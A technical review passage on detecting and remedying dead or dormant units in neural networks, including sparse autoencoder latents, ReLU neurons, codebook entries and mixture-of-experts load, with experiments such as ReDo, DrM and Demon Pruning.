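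Tokens in real text are not independent, which weakens the bound. Suppose the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a latent for a certain disease fires about 50 times in any document on that disease and never elsewhere. The documents are now the independent samples, so if the latent fires in none of them, that shows only that fewer than about 3 documents in 10,000 mention the disease. The latent could still fire on 1.5 tokens in 100,000, which is 50 times the limit for independent tokens. In general, the bound becomes 3m/N, where N is the number of tokens and m is the average number of firings in a document that has any. Taking fewer tokens from each of more documents tightens the bound, but shuffling the tokens doesn't, because they still come from the same 10,000 documents.

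The choice of dataset matters just as much. If one web page in 100,000 is about the disease, a sample of 10,000 pages has a 90% chance of containing none, in which case the latent will look dead. In a medical collection where one document in 100 is about the disease, the same latent would fire about 5,000 times. Checking several kinds of text, as Dewulf and colleagues did for Laguna-XS.2, reduces this risk.

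Single batches give the least reliable counts. In a batch of 4,096 tokens, a latent that fires once per 10,000 tokens has a 66% chance of not firing. The 10,000-step windows in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* avoid this problem but detect deaths late. A latent that fires at the start of one window and then dies still counts as live for that window, so almost 20,000 steps, a fifth of the paper's longest training run, can pass before it is counted as dead. Tracking the number of steps since each latent last fired would halve the delay.

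The same paper tracks a recovery rate, the share of latents silent in one window that fire in the next. This rate counts latents that merely fire rarely along with those that have been revived. A latent that fires once per window on average has a 63% chance of firing in the window after a silent one, even if its weights never change. A high recovery rate is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works, unless the recovered latents keep firing.

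Whether a latent counts as dead can depend on the length of the window in which it must fire. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents on 200 million artificial samples, generated from 16,384 known features so that they could check what each latent had learned. In two of the designs they tested, more latents were counted as dead when only about 15 could be active per sample, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. These latents still fired occasionally, but at intervals far longer than the window.

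The paper counts dead latents over a million samples. A latent that fires on average once per million samples has a 37% chance of looking dead in such a count, but would fire about 200 times in a run of 200 million. The auxiliary loss may also fail to revive it. If the loss applies only to latents that have been silent for a whole window, a single chance firing excludes the latent until it has been silent for another full window.

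These near-dead latents do not appear to represent rare features, because the rarest feature in the artificial data appears in about one sample in 2,000, and a latent that tracked it would fire around 500 times per million samples. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that training had settled into a poor solution. Nobody knows how rare the rarest feature of a real language model is, so latents that almost never fire there could reflect either rare features or a poor solution. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* suggests that limited data explains part of the inactivity in its largest autoencoder, which has 131,072 latents.

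### Neurons with weak outputs or no gradient

Under the strictest test, a neuron is dead if it outputs zero on the whole training set, but Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found that 512 training images were enough in practice, or 2,048 for ImageNet. By the 3/N rule, a neuron that is silent on 2,048 images might still be active on up to 0.15% of all images. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes makes up only about 0.1% of the images, so a neuron that responded to a single class would have about a 13% chance of being counted as dead.

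Such mistakes could be harmful, because Dufort-Labbé and colleagues delete the neurons that fail the test. But in their ResNet-18 experiments, deleting these neurons during training gave nearly the same accuracy as keeping them, so few can have been on the way to becoming useful.

The dormancy score uses a relative threshold instead. Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024), in *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of why trial-and-error learners lose the ability to learn, give the formula from Sokar and colleagues:

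score of a neuron = its average absolute output / the average of this quantity over its layer

A neuron is dormant if its score is at most τ (tau). Klein and colleagues attribute the measure's popularity to its simplicity.

The disadvantage of a relative score is that one neuron can change whether all the others count as dormant. Suppose a layer has 100 neurons that each have an average output of 1, so every score is 1. If one neuron's average output grows to 1,000, the layer's average rises to about 11 and the other 99 scores fall to 0.09. With τ at 0.1, 99% of the layer now counts as dormant, although those neurons haven't changed. If every output in the layer shrinks by a factor of 1,000, every score stays at 1 and no neuron counts as dormant. If every neuron in the layer is dead, the formula divides zero by zero, so the software needs a special rule to report that the layer is dead.

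The size of a neuron's output is also a poor guide to its importance, because the next layer can multiply a weak output by a large weight. Klein and colleagues mention multiplying the size of the neuron's output by the size of its weights instead.

Some neurons stop learning even though their outputs are large. The tanh activation function maps any sum to a value between −1 and 1, and its slope is nearly zero at both ends. If a tanh neuron's sum is around 5 for every input, its output is always about 0.9999 and its slope is about 0.0002. The neuron passes on almost no information and gets almost no gradient, but its dormancy score may be the highest in the layer. Klein and colleagues call such neurons saturated, and they also apply the term to ReLU neurons whose sum is positive for every input. These ReLU neurons still learn, but the activation function no longer makes their output nonlinear.

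In *Silent Neuron Theory and Plasticity Preservation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, He and Liu (2025) argue that tests based on outputs alone are incomplete, because a neuron with zero output may still get a gradient and an active neuron may get none. They therefore call a neuron silent only if both its output and its gradient are zero.

The strength of this argument depends on the activation function. For a plain ReLU neuron that is off for every input, the extra test adds nothing. The argument is stronger for tanh, which is steepest where its output is zero, and for smooth functions such as GELU. It also holds for an active neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, because they block the gradient.

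He and Liu's own measurements suggest that the output test was adequate in the case they studied, an agent that picks the quality of streamed video as network bandwidth changes. The share of neurons that fell to zero output and never recovered was close to the share with zero output at any given time, so few of the inactive neurons were about to recover.

Gradient tests can also misclassify neurons. A well-trained network has small gradients everywhere, so a fixed cut-off will eventually count healthy neurons as dead. Gradients from different examples can also cancel out in a batch average. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, keeps changing a dead neuron's weights, so a change in its weights doesn't prove that the neuron is learning from the task.

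The choice of which gradient to record also matters. The gradient with respect to a dead neuron's output can be large, because a higher output might lower the loss. The ReLU blocks this gradient before it reaches the incoming weights, so only the gradient with respect to those weights shows whether the neuron can learn.

### Codebooks in which every entry is used

Utilization is the share of codebook entries that are assigned to at least one input, so it doesn't measure how evenly the entries are used. If one entry in a 1,024-entry codebook is assigned to 90% of the inputs and the other 1,023 split the remaining 10% equally, utilization is still 100%.

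Usage perplexity measures how evenly the entries are used. If p_k is the share of inputs assigned to entry k, then

usage perplexity = exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

Usage perplexity equals the number of entries, 1,024, when all entries are used equally. In the example, the dominant entry contributes 0.095 to the sum in the exponent and the other entries together contribute 0.923, so the usage perplexity is e^1.018, or about 2.8. The codebook carries about 1.5 bits per input, the same as a codebook with 2.8 equally used entries, instead of the 10 bits it would carry with equal use.

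Usage perplexity alone is not enough either. A codebook with three equally used entries and 1,021 dead ones has a usage perplexity of 3, almost the same as in the example, but it needs a different repair. Its dead entries get no inputs to learn from, while the rare entries in the example still get some. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends reporting both figures, along with the average squared distance between inputs and their assigned entries.

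They illustrate the point by drawing data points at random from one disk and codebook entries from another. With the disks far apart, utilization was 2% and usage perplexity was 3.8. With the disks on top of each other, utilization was 100% and usage perplexity was 344.9. When they kept the centres together and shrank the disk of entries, utilization fell only slightly, but usage perplexity dropped sharply and the distances grew. The entries were not trained, so the test shows how the measures behave, not how often codebooks collapse.

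The window affects codebooks as well. A batch of 32 images, each with a 32 by 32 grid, contains 32,768 assignments. That is enough to give each of 1,024 entries 32 assignments on average, but a codebook with 262,144 entries could never exceed 12.5% utilization in such a batch, even if every entry were healthy. Measuring over a large validation set makes utilization look too high instead, because one assignment among tens of millions is enough for an entry to count as used.

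Reporting the full list of assignment counts avoids most of these problems. Readers can use it to compute both summary figures, see which entries are dead, and apply a different minimum later.

### Experts with low or uneven load

An expert rarely gets exactly zero tokens, so researchers often set the threshold higher. In *SAGE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with 12 layers of eight routed experts. They class an expert as dead if its load in the current batch is below 10% of an even share, which works out to 1.25% of the assignments. In a batch with 100,000 assignments, an expert could process 1,200 tokens and learn from all of them but still count as dead, so "underused" would be a better word.

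Throughout training, fewer than 5% of the experts were dead by this measure, and the share fell over time. But 5% of 96 experts is almost five, and the percentage doesn't show how they are distributed across layers. Five dead experts in five different layers would leave each of those layers with seven working experts, while four in the same layer would halve that layer's capacity. The percentage also doesn't show whether the same few experts are always underused or a changing group happens to be underused in each batch.

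An expert's load can mean its total routing weight or the number of examples it processes. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, define an expert's importance as the sum of its routing weights over a batch. They penalize the squared coefficient of variation of these sums, which is zero if all experts are equally important. They note that experts with equal importance can still process very different numbers of examples. An expert that gets 10 tokens with a weight of 0.9 each has an importance of 9, and so does one that gets 90 tokens with a weight of 0.1 each. Shazeer and colleagues added a second loss term to even out the number of examples, mainly to avoid memory and speed problems on distributed hardware.

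Summary measures of load balance can miss a dead expert. Suppose one of 100 experts gets no tokens and the other 99 share them equally. The coefficient of variation is 0.10, the same as if half the experts were 10% above the average load and half were 10% below. MaxVio (short for maximal violation) is the busiest expert's load minus the mean load, divided by the mean. Here it is only 0.01, which looks almost perfectly balanced. MaxVio is useful for engineers because the busiest expert determines how long the others wait, but the smallest load is the better check for dead experts.

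### Busy units that do the same work

Redundant units pass all of these checks. Suppose a codebook's 1,024 entries form 512 nearly identical pairs. If inputs are divided equally among all the entries, utilization is 100% and usage perplexity is 1,024, but the decoder receives only 512 distinguishable vectors, so each position carries 9 useful bits instead of 10. Identical experts would also pass every load check if the router divided tokens among them at random. A codebook can also reach full utilization while its entries vary in only a few dimensions, as covered with the codebook experiments.

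In SynthSAEBench's tests of sparse autoencoders, the design that would rank best by number of dead latents matched the known features poorly. Matching pursuit autoencoders, which select latents one at a time to fit what the earlier ones left unexplained, never had any dead latents and had the most accurate reconstructions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that this design exploits accidental overlaps between features to improve its reconstructions without learning the features themselves.

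When the true features are unknown, researchers can look for duplicates by comparing the directions of dictionary entries. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, a TopK autoencoder for the small language model Pythia 70M had only 2.3% dead latents with 16 active per token. But its two most similar entries had a similarity of 0.986, where 1 means the same direction.

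The paper argues that TopK autoencoders concentrate on a small group of near-identical latents, but the evidence for widespread duplication is weaker than the maximum similarity suggests, because the maximum describes only one pair. At the 90th percentile, similarity was 0.33 for TopK and 0.69 for the paper's own method, whose dictionary was therefore more redundant by that measure. The paper treats a higher 90th percentile as better in its Pythia results but a lower one as better in its results for a larger model.

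Uneven use is not always a fault either. With 128 active latents per token, the TopK autoencoder for Pythia had 12% dead latents, but the busiest tenth of the dictionary accounted for 86% of all firings. Its usage perplexity, calculated from the paper's entropy figure, was about 530 out of 4,096. The paper's own method had a usage perplexity of about 1,770 and only 3% dead latents, but TopK reconstructed the activations better.

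Some latents in a good dictionary should fire more often than others. The most common feature in SynthSAEBench is about 800 times as frequent as the rarest, so an autoencoder that recovered every feature perfectly would have very uneven firing frequencies. Even use is a more sensible target for experts, because an overloaded expert slows down the hardware, and for codebooks that need to carry as many bits as possible.

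### What to log, and what it costs

A single percentage of dead units hides most of the errors described above. The following records would make them visible:

- **Activity counts.** For every unit in every layer, keep a running total of the inputs on which it was active, and save the totals at regular intervals. Subtracting one saved total from another gives the count for any window between them. In training that runs on many devices, the totals must cover all of them, because a unit can be silent on one device and active on another.
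- **Document counts.** A second total, for the number of different documents or images in which the unit was active, makes it possible to correct the 3/N bound for clustered firings.
- **Strength and gradient.** For neurons, record the smallest, largest and average output, and the size of the gradient for the incoming weights before weight decay. The smallest and largest outputs reveal saturated neurons. For experts, record the sum of the routing weights as well as the number of tokens.
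- **A fixed test set.** Run the same varied inputs through every saved version of the model. Otherwise a change in the training data can look like a wave of deaths.
- **Duplicates.** From time to time, compare the directions of codebook or dictionary entries. For experts, whose weights can differ even when they compute the same thing, compare outputs on the same tokens.

Counting dead units takes little memory, storage or computation. For an autoencoder with 131,072 latents, keeping an eight-byte total for each latent takes about 1 MB of memory. Saving those totals every 1,000 steps takes about 105 MB of storage over 100,000 steps. The method in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, which includes a running average of every latent's activity, needed less than 0.1% more computation than a plain TopK autoencoder. Running one extra batch through a network every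 1,000 steps, without updating the weights, adds about 0.03% to training time if the backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass.

Comparing every pair of 131,072 dictionary entries with 4,096 dimensions each takes about 70 trillion multiplications, which a modern GPU can do in seconds. That is too slow to repeat at every training step but fast enough to run on every saved checkpoint.

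Deletion tests take the most computation of any check, because each one requires running the test set again without the unit. Researchers could feasibly test all 384 experts in one layer of Kimi K2, but they would have to sample the latents in a large dictionary. Deleting units one at a time also cannot measure how much duplicates contribute. If two experts perform the same function, removing either may change the loss little, and the loss rises only when both are removed.

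## Experiments on reviving dead neurons

Most experiments on reviving neurons come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error and its training targets keep changing. Resetting inactive neurons has raised scores substantially in some of these experiments and not at all in others. Researchers still disagree about whether dead neurons cause a network to lose its ability to learn or merely accompany that loss.

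### ReDo and the Atari agents

Sokar and colleagues tracked the neurons of deep Q-networks (DQN), agents that learn to predict the future score from each possible action in an Atari game. The share of neurons with zero output rose steadily during training, and those neurons rarely became active again. The share rose faster when the agents made more gradient updates per step of play (a higher replay ratio).

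Dormant neurons seem to accumulate mainly because the targets move. A DQN's target for one prediction depends on its own predictions for later states, so the target changes as the network learns. To isolate this effect, Sokar and colleagues trained a small image classifier on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number rose, jumping at each shuffle. Agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games also accumulated dormant neurons, but not when their targets were fixed too.

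Their remedy, ReDo (short for "recycling dormant neurons"), pauses normal training every 1,000 steps and does the following:

1. Run a batch of 64 examples through the network and compute each neuron's dormancy score, its average output relative to its layer.
2. Select every neuron with a score at or below a threshold τ, usually 0.1.
3. Redraw the incoming weights of these neurons from the distribution used at initialization.
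4. Set their outgoing weights to zero.

The last step protects what the network has already learned. A neuron with output a and outgoing weight v adds v · a to a sum in the next layer. For a dead neuron, this term is zero before the reset because a is zero, and it stays zero afterwards because the reset sets v to zero. The reset therefore leaves the network's output unchanged when τ = 0, but changes it slightly when τ = 0.1 because some of the selected neurons had small nonzero outputs.

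The neuron can then learn again, with a delay of one step. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the sum in the next layer, the gradient for the outgoing weight v is δ · a, which is non-zero on inputs that activate the neuron. The gradient for the incoming weights contains the factor v, so it is zero until the first update changes v. Random outgoing weights would avoid the delay but disturb the output, and they led to lower scores in a test on five games.

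Sokar and colleagues tested ReDo on 17 Atari games with five runs per game. DQN's scores collapsed without ReDo as the replay ratio rose from 0.25 to 2, but agents with ReDo benefited from the extra updates. An agent with ReDo and a replay ratio of 1 scored about as well after 2.5 million frames as one with a ratio of 0.25 did after 10 million, with the same number of updates. ReDo also did better than weight decay or periodically resetting a whole late layer. Resetting random neurons or the most active ones instead made the scores collapse.

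ReDo helped much less on simulated robots trained with a different algorithm, soft actor-critic. At the default network size, it brought no gain. Sokar and colleagues suggested that these networks had more neurons than they needed, so they repeated one task, a four-legged walker, with narrower layers. At half the width, the average return was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without it. At a quarter of the width, it was 2,115 with ReDo and 2,016 without it. Both differences fit this explanation but are smaller than the margins of error, so they support it only weakly.

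### Other rules for choosing neurons

An older method, continual backpropagation, ranks neurons by usefulness instead of looking for inactive ones. Dohare, Mahmood and Sutton proposed it in 2021, and a later version appeared in *Nature* in 2024. The preprint *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports that networks trained with standard methods gradually lost the ability to learn over a sequence of thousands of ImageNet tasks, and that continual backpropagation prevented this.

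As Klein and colleagues describe it, the algorithm updates a running utility for each neuron after every gradient step, based on the size of the neuron's output and weights. It then resets a small percentage of the least useful neurons in each layer in the same way as ReDo. It also clears the optimizer's running averages for those neurons, because these averages would otherwise push the new weights in directions computed for the old ones. A counter prevents recently reset neurons from being reset again before they have had time to learn.

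Continual backpropagation resets a fixed percentage of neurons, so it resets some even when all of them are useful, while ReDo resets none if none is below the threshold. Continual backpropagation also uses more memory and computation because it updates the utilities at every step. Sokar and colleagues compared the two selection rules on the same reset schedule and found similar scores, so ReDo's simpler rule seems adequate for Atari.

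A fixed threshold treats a neuron that responds to rare inputs like one that has failed. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2024) instead resets a neuron when its current gap without activating exceeds a chosen percentile of its own past gaps. If a neuron is active on half of all inputs, independently, the 99th percentile is about 7 inputs, compared with about 460 for a neuron that is active on 1% of inputs.

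But the percentile has to be far above 99. By definition, about one gap in 100 exceeds the 99th percentile, so a healthy neuron that is active on half of all inputs would lose its weights about once every 200 inputs. A higher percentile makes these mistakes rarer but leaves dead neurons idle for longer. A change of task can also silence a healthy neuron for a while, which can't be predicted from its history.

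*Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) tested ReGraMa, which uses gradients to choose which neurons to reset, on four tasks in which a simulated humanoid or dog has to stand or walk. Agents trained with ReGraMa had higher returns and fewer inactive neurons than both the agents trained with ReDo and the unmodified agent. The results are averages over only four runs per task, but they fit the earlier finding that a weakly active neuron may still be learning.

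He and Liu reset only the neurons they call silent, which have zero output and zero gradient. They tested this on their video-streaming agent by switching its connection abruptly between low and high bandwidth. An ordinary agent that had learned the high-bandwidth setting could not regain its original performance there after a period of low bandwidth. Resets improved the quality-of-experience score by 178% in this test, but by only 1.6% on recorded real-world connections without the artificial switches. Percentage gains can look very large because the score subtracts penalties for stalls and changes in quality, so it can be close to zero. Even so, the contrast suggests that resets help much more when the task changes abruptly.

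*Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Todorov, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues, 2025) compares several remedies on agents that learn multiple grid-world tasks at once. The agents use one of three designs: a network shared by all tasks, a mixture of experts, or a mixture whose experts must produce dissimilar representations. The table gives the scores on the five-task benchmark, where the maximum is 1.

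| Remedy | Shared network | Mixture of experts | Dissimilar experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| ReDo | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Periodic layer resets | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Weight decay | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Layer normalization | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Gradual pruning of small weights | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

ReDo clearly helped the shared network. For the other two designs, the confidence intervals with and without ReDo overlap. Deleting weights worked about as well as reviving neurons, which is surprising if the agents' problem was a shortage of working capacity.

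### Preventing neurons from dying

**Activation functions.** A leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small slope, such as 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. With that slope, a neuron with a negative sum still gets a gradient, but it is 100 times smaller than it would be for a positive sum. When Sokar and colleagues gave their Atari agents leaky ReLUs, the number of dormant neurons fell only slightly, and scores still dropped during training unless they added ReDo. The number may have fallen so little partly because a leaky neuron whose sum is always negative has outputs about a hundredth of the normal size, so it counts as dormant at τ = 0.1 even though it can learn. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues also found inactive neurons in image classifiers with leaky ReLU and with Swish, a smooth function.

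Concatenated ReLU (CReLU) gives each neuron two outputs, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z), so one of them is positive unless the neuron's summed input z is exactly zero. However, the next layer then receives twice as many inputs and needs twice as many weights. Klein and colleagues report that CReLU reduced dead neurons and helped agents adapt after a change of task. They also note that networks with various activation functions still lose learning ability, so the choice of function cannot be the root cause of that loss.

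**Initialization.** Wider layers make a whole network less likely to start dead, and small positive biases let more neurons start out active. But wider layers use more memory and computation, and a large positive bias can keep a neuron on for every input, which makes it linear. Neither method addresses neurons that die later in training. Sokar and colleagues' agents started with few dormant neurons, but many more became dormant during training, and doubling or quadrupling the width left the percentage of dormant neurons about the same.

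A related method, L2Init, penalizes the distance between the weights and their initial values throughout training. This keeps the network close to a state from which it could learn quickly. But the initial weights are random, so the penalty can also counteract what the network has learned about the task.

**Normalization.** Layer normalization shifts and rescales a layer's sums so that, for each input, they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Unless the sums are all equal, some will be positive, so the layer's neurons can't all be off (although learned biases added afterwards can undo this). A neuron that is off can still get a gradient, because its sum affects the mean and standard deviation used to rescale the other sums in the layer. Klein and colleagues cite experiments in which this gradient revived dead ReLU neurons.

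Four of the six combined methods that Klein and colleagues reviewed include layer normalization, usually with good results. But in Todorov and colleagues' agents, layer normalization left very few dormant neurons and still gave the worst scores for every design, and the layers' outputs varied in far fewer independent directions. They suspect it blurs the differences between tasks. Layer normalization also changes the effective learning rate. If the incoming weights double in size, the normalized sums stay the same, so a step of a given size changes the layer's behaviour less.

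**Learning rate and weight decay.** High learning rates and small batches both killed more neurons in Dufort-Labbé and colleagues' experiments. Sokar and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the default for Atari agents with a replay ratio of 1, which reduced dormancy and improved scores. Many neurons still went dormant, and the default learning rate with ReDo scored higher. Smaller steps also mean the network learns less from each update.

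Weight decay can make the problem worse, because it pulls neurons towards the boundary between on and off. In Dufort-Labbé and colleagues' image classifiers, stronger regularization led to more dead neurons. Weight decay also cannot revive a neuron that is already dead. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a neuron in a two-layer network is off for every training input, weight decay shrinks its weight and bias by the same factor, so the sum of its weighted input and bias moves towards zero but never changes sign.

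### Are dead neurons a cause or a symptom?

ReDo provides the best evidence that dormant neurons are a cause of poor performance. Resetting them raised Atari scores, while resetting other neurons lowered them. However, the comparison with other neurons does not show that revival caused the gain, because resetting an active neuron destroys something the network is using and would be harmful whether or not dormant neurons matter.

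The choice of threshold weakens the case further. With τ = 0, ReDo resets only neurons that are silent on the sampled batch, so this setting is the cleanest test of revival. Sokar and colleagues used 0.1 for most experiments because it scored better than 0 or 0.025. At least part of the benefit therefore came from replacing neurons that were weak but not dead. Fresh weights may have helped for reasons other than revival, such as undoing the growth of the old weights.

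Networks can also lose learning ability without any dead neurons. Klein and colleagues summarize work by Lyle and others in which a change of task saturated ReLU neurons by making their weighted sums positive for every input. No test for dead neurons would flag these neurons, but if every neuron in a layer is saturated this way, the layer is linear on the data. A network made only of such layers could not represent even the absolute value of a number.

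Lyle and others also propose a cause that does not involve inactive neurons. As an agent improves, it has to predict larger future scores. Its network tends to store the large average of these scores in its weights instead of its biases, and large errors produce large gradients, which make the weights grow. In their account, this growth makes training harder because the loss changes more sharply from one step to the next. They report that large targets can damage learning even when the task does not change.

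This rival explanation is also incomplete. In a study described by Klein and colleagues, an optimizer designed to find flatter regions of the loss did find them, but agents with periodic resets scored higher despite much sharper curvature. Klein and colleagues conclude in their survey that the field has found many correlations but has rarely established causes.

Todorov and colleagues showed that reducing neuron dormancy may not restore performance. Layer normalization nearly eliminated dormant neurons but gave the worst scores. In the design with dissimilar experts, ReDo reduced dormancy but did not improve performance.

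Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *DrM*, provide a different kind of challenge to ReDo. Their method, also called DrM, changes live and dormant neurons alike. Every 200,000 frames, it replaces each weight in the fully connected layers with a mixture:

new weight = α · old weight + (1 − α) · random weight

α equals 1 − 2β, where β is the share of dormant neurons, but is kept between 0.2 and 0.9. If 30% of the neurons are dormant, α is 0.4, so each new weight is 40% its old value and 60% a random value. Even with no dormant neurons, α is 0.9, so each new weight is 10% random.

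On three robotic manipulation tasks, DrM did better than both resetting only dormant neurons and a version of DrM that used ReDo. Xu, Zheng and colleagues speculate that disturbing the live neurons makes the agent try more varied behaviour. DrM also adjusts exploration directly, by adding more noise to the agent's actions when dormancy is high. On tasks with a robotic hand, removing either the weight mixing or this exploration rule lowered the final success rate by close to 40%, so neither alone explains the method's success.

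One variation suggests that fresh randomness is not essential. When the researchers mixed in the network's own initial weights instead of new random ones, performance fell by 10% on one task and stayed about the same on another. Much of the benefit may therefore come from moving the weights back towards their starting point, which fits both the weight-growth and dead-neuron explanations.

The timing of dormancy also differed. Sokar and colleagues' Atari agents accumulated dormant neurons as they trained. In a robot-hopping task, Xu, Zheng and colleagues found that a high share of neurons were dormant at the start. The share fell as the robot learned to crawl, stand and hop, even before its reward rose. So a high share can mean that an agent has not yet learned varied behavior, or that it has lost the ability to learn.

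Plasticity injection, another method in the survey, can at least test whether ability has been lost. It freezes the last part of the network, h, and adds two copies of a freshly initialized part, g:

output = h (frozen) + g (trainable) − g (frozen)

The two copies cancel at first, so the output doesn't change, but the trainable copy can learn. If the agent then improves sharply, its old layers were limiting its learning. The new copy has live neurons, small weights and a fresh starting point, so the test can't show which of these caused the improvement. A decisive experiment would have to revive the dead neurons without changing the size of the weights, and compare this with shrinking the weights without reviving the dead neurons.

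The evidence so far suggests that dead neurons play a limited causal role in the loss of learning ability. They reduce the capacity available for new tasks, and reviving them can help when that capacity is scarce. However, a network can also lose learning ability without dead neurons, and the number of dead neurons is not a reliable measure of how much it has lost.

### Neuron death as a way to shrink networks

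Dead neurons can be useful in a network that only has to do one task, because deleting them makes the network smaller and faster. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues developed a method that encourages neurons to die. They named it Demon Pruning after Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that lets molecules pass through a door in only one direction.

Noisy training steps move the weights of a live ReLU neuron and sometimes push it across the boundary between on and off. Its gradient then vanishes, so the noise no longer moves its weights and it stays off. Experiments with small networks on handwritten digits supported this account. Training with only the noise from ordinary gradient steps killed about as many neurons as normal training. Noise that also moved the weights of dead neurons left far fewer dead, presumably because some of them turned back on.

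Demon Pruning adds random noise to the weights of live neurons only. It also penalizes the scale factors in the normalization layers, which pushes the neurons' sums towards zero. The penalty rises early in training and then fades, so that the network can recover some accuracy with its surviving neurons. The method deletes dead neurons every 1,000 steps.

The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 image classifier trained on ImageNet with Adam, a widely used optimizer.

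| Neurons removed | Weights removed | Accuracy | Training time | Arithmetic per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 62% | 80% | 71.5% | 81% | 49% |
| 74% | 90% | 66.3% | 61% | 34% |

The best competing methods that also remove whole neurons reached 68.7% and 64.2% accuracy at similar numbers of weights. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Dufort-Labbé and colleagues ran those methods with the settings recommended for them and without the changing penalty. With another common optimizer, gradient descent with momentum, the advantage was small or absent, and competing methods did better on one network at high levels of pruning.

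Making more neurons die lowered the accuracy of the two smaller networks by 3.5 and 8.6 percentage points. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much speed and memory matter, and on whether the network will later have to learn another task, since deleted neurons can't be revived. The ImageNet tests measured accuracy only on the original task.

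## Experiments on unused codebook entries

A dead codebook entry is easier to revive than a dead neuron. Overwriting the entry with a recent encoder output makes it the closest entry to that output, so it can start learning immediately. Several remedies bring utilization close to 100%, but not all of them improve the reconstructions, and a codebook with every entry in use can still waste most of its dimensions.

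### How a vector quantizer trains

Let z be the encoder's output at one grid position and c the closest codebook entry, which the decoder receives in place of z. The VQ-VAE minimizes

loss = reconstruction error + ‖sg[z] − c‖² + β · ‖z − sg[c]‖²

where sg, short for "stop-gradient", marks a quantity that the training software treats as a constant. The middle term moves the entry towards the encoder output without affecting the encoder. The last term, called the commitment term, moves the encoder output towards the entry. A common value for β is 0.25.

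The encoder also has to learn from the reconstruction error, but a tiny change in z almost never changes which entry is closest, so the decoder's input stays the same and the true gradient is zero. The straight-through estimator instead takes the gradient at c and applies it to z. This approximation is good when z and c are close, but otherwise the gradient can have the wrong sign. For example, suppose the reconstruction error is the square of the decoder's input, z is 0.2 and the closest entry, c, is −0.3. The gradient at c is −0.6, which pushes z up, but the gradient at z is 0.4, which would push it down.

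Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *NSVQ* that this error is part of a feedback loop. Dead entries leave larger gaps between z and c, which make the encoder's gradients less accurate, so the encoder drifts further from the codebook and more entries die. To test the role of drift, they multiplied the encoder's learning rate by factors from 0.1 to 10. In an ordinary model, the encoder drifted more at higher rates, utilization collapsed and the reconstructions became far worse. With two of the remedies described below, the encoder still drifted more at higher rates, but utilization and image quality barely changed. This is good evidence that drift can kill entries, but weaker evidence for the rest of the loop, because a high learning rate can harm training in other ways.

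The commitment term limits drift by keeping the encoder's outputs near the codebook entries. In *Continuous First, Discrete Later*, Zhao, Karagodin and colleagues (2026) removed this term from VQGAN, a relative of the VQ-VAE whose extra losses favour realistic detail. Utilization of a 1,024-entry codebook fell from 82.7% to 3.7%.

Most of the experiments below report rFID, which compares the statistics of original and reconstructed images after an image classifier has processed them. Lower rFID is better, but scores can't be compared across datasets or set-ups. Some experiments report PSNR, which measures pixel accuracy in decibels, and higher is better.

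### Replacing unused entries

The audio codec SoundStream replaces rarely used entries with random encoder outputs from the current batch. At the end of each pass through the data, *NSVQ* instead overwrites every entry that had no inputs with a copy of a live one, plus a little noise. The copy and the original then share the original's inputs. This helps if those inputs were varied, but if they were nearly identical, the copy raises utilization and adds almost no information.

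*Soft Convex Quantization* notes that the timing of replacing unused codebook entries needs careful tuning. As with neuron resets, replacing entries too soon can remove some that are rarely used but not dead.

Zhao and colleagues trained VQGAN on 20,000 photographs, with and without a standard package of unused-entry replacement, moving-average updates and k-means initialization. With 16,384 codebook entries, the package raised utilization about twelvefold, from 8.0% to 99.9%, and improved rFID by 14%, from 81.0 to 69.7. Replacement may account for only part of that improvement.

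Using more than twice as many codebook entries made little difference to quality in a test on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Lu and colleagues measured 82% utilization and a score of 15.38 for a model whose only remedy for dead entries was replacement. A model without replacement, whose encoder they froze late in training, used only 36% of its entries but had a better score, 14.87. The model with replacement did slightly better on the other three quality measures, including PSNR (27.35 against 27.14).

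### Moving averages and k-means starts

Many quantizers update their entries with a moving average instead of a gradient step. In a simple version, if m is the mean of the encoder outputs closest to an entry in the current batch, the update is

new c = 0.99 · c + 0.01 · m

Updating codebook entries with moving averages smooths out noise between batches, which can help live entries keep up with the encoder. It cannot revive dead entries, because an entry with no inputs has nothing to average and stays where it is.

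K-means initialization places the codebook entries at the centres of clusters of encoder outputs. To test whether good initialization is enough to keep entries in use, Lu and colleagues first trained an autoencoder without a quantizer until it converged, placed the entries by k-means, and then switched on quantization. Utilization still fell as the encoder kept changing. Some systems therefore repeat k-means every few passes through the data, as Gu and Diao (2024) mention in *ESC*, a paper on speech compression.

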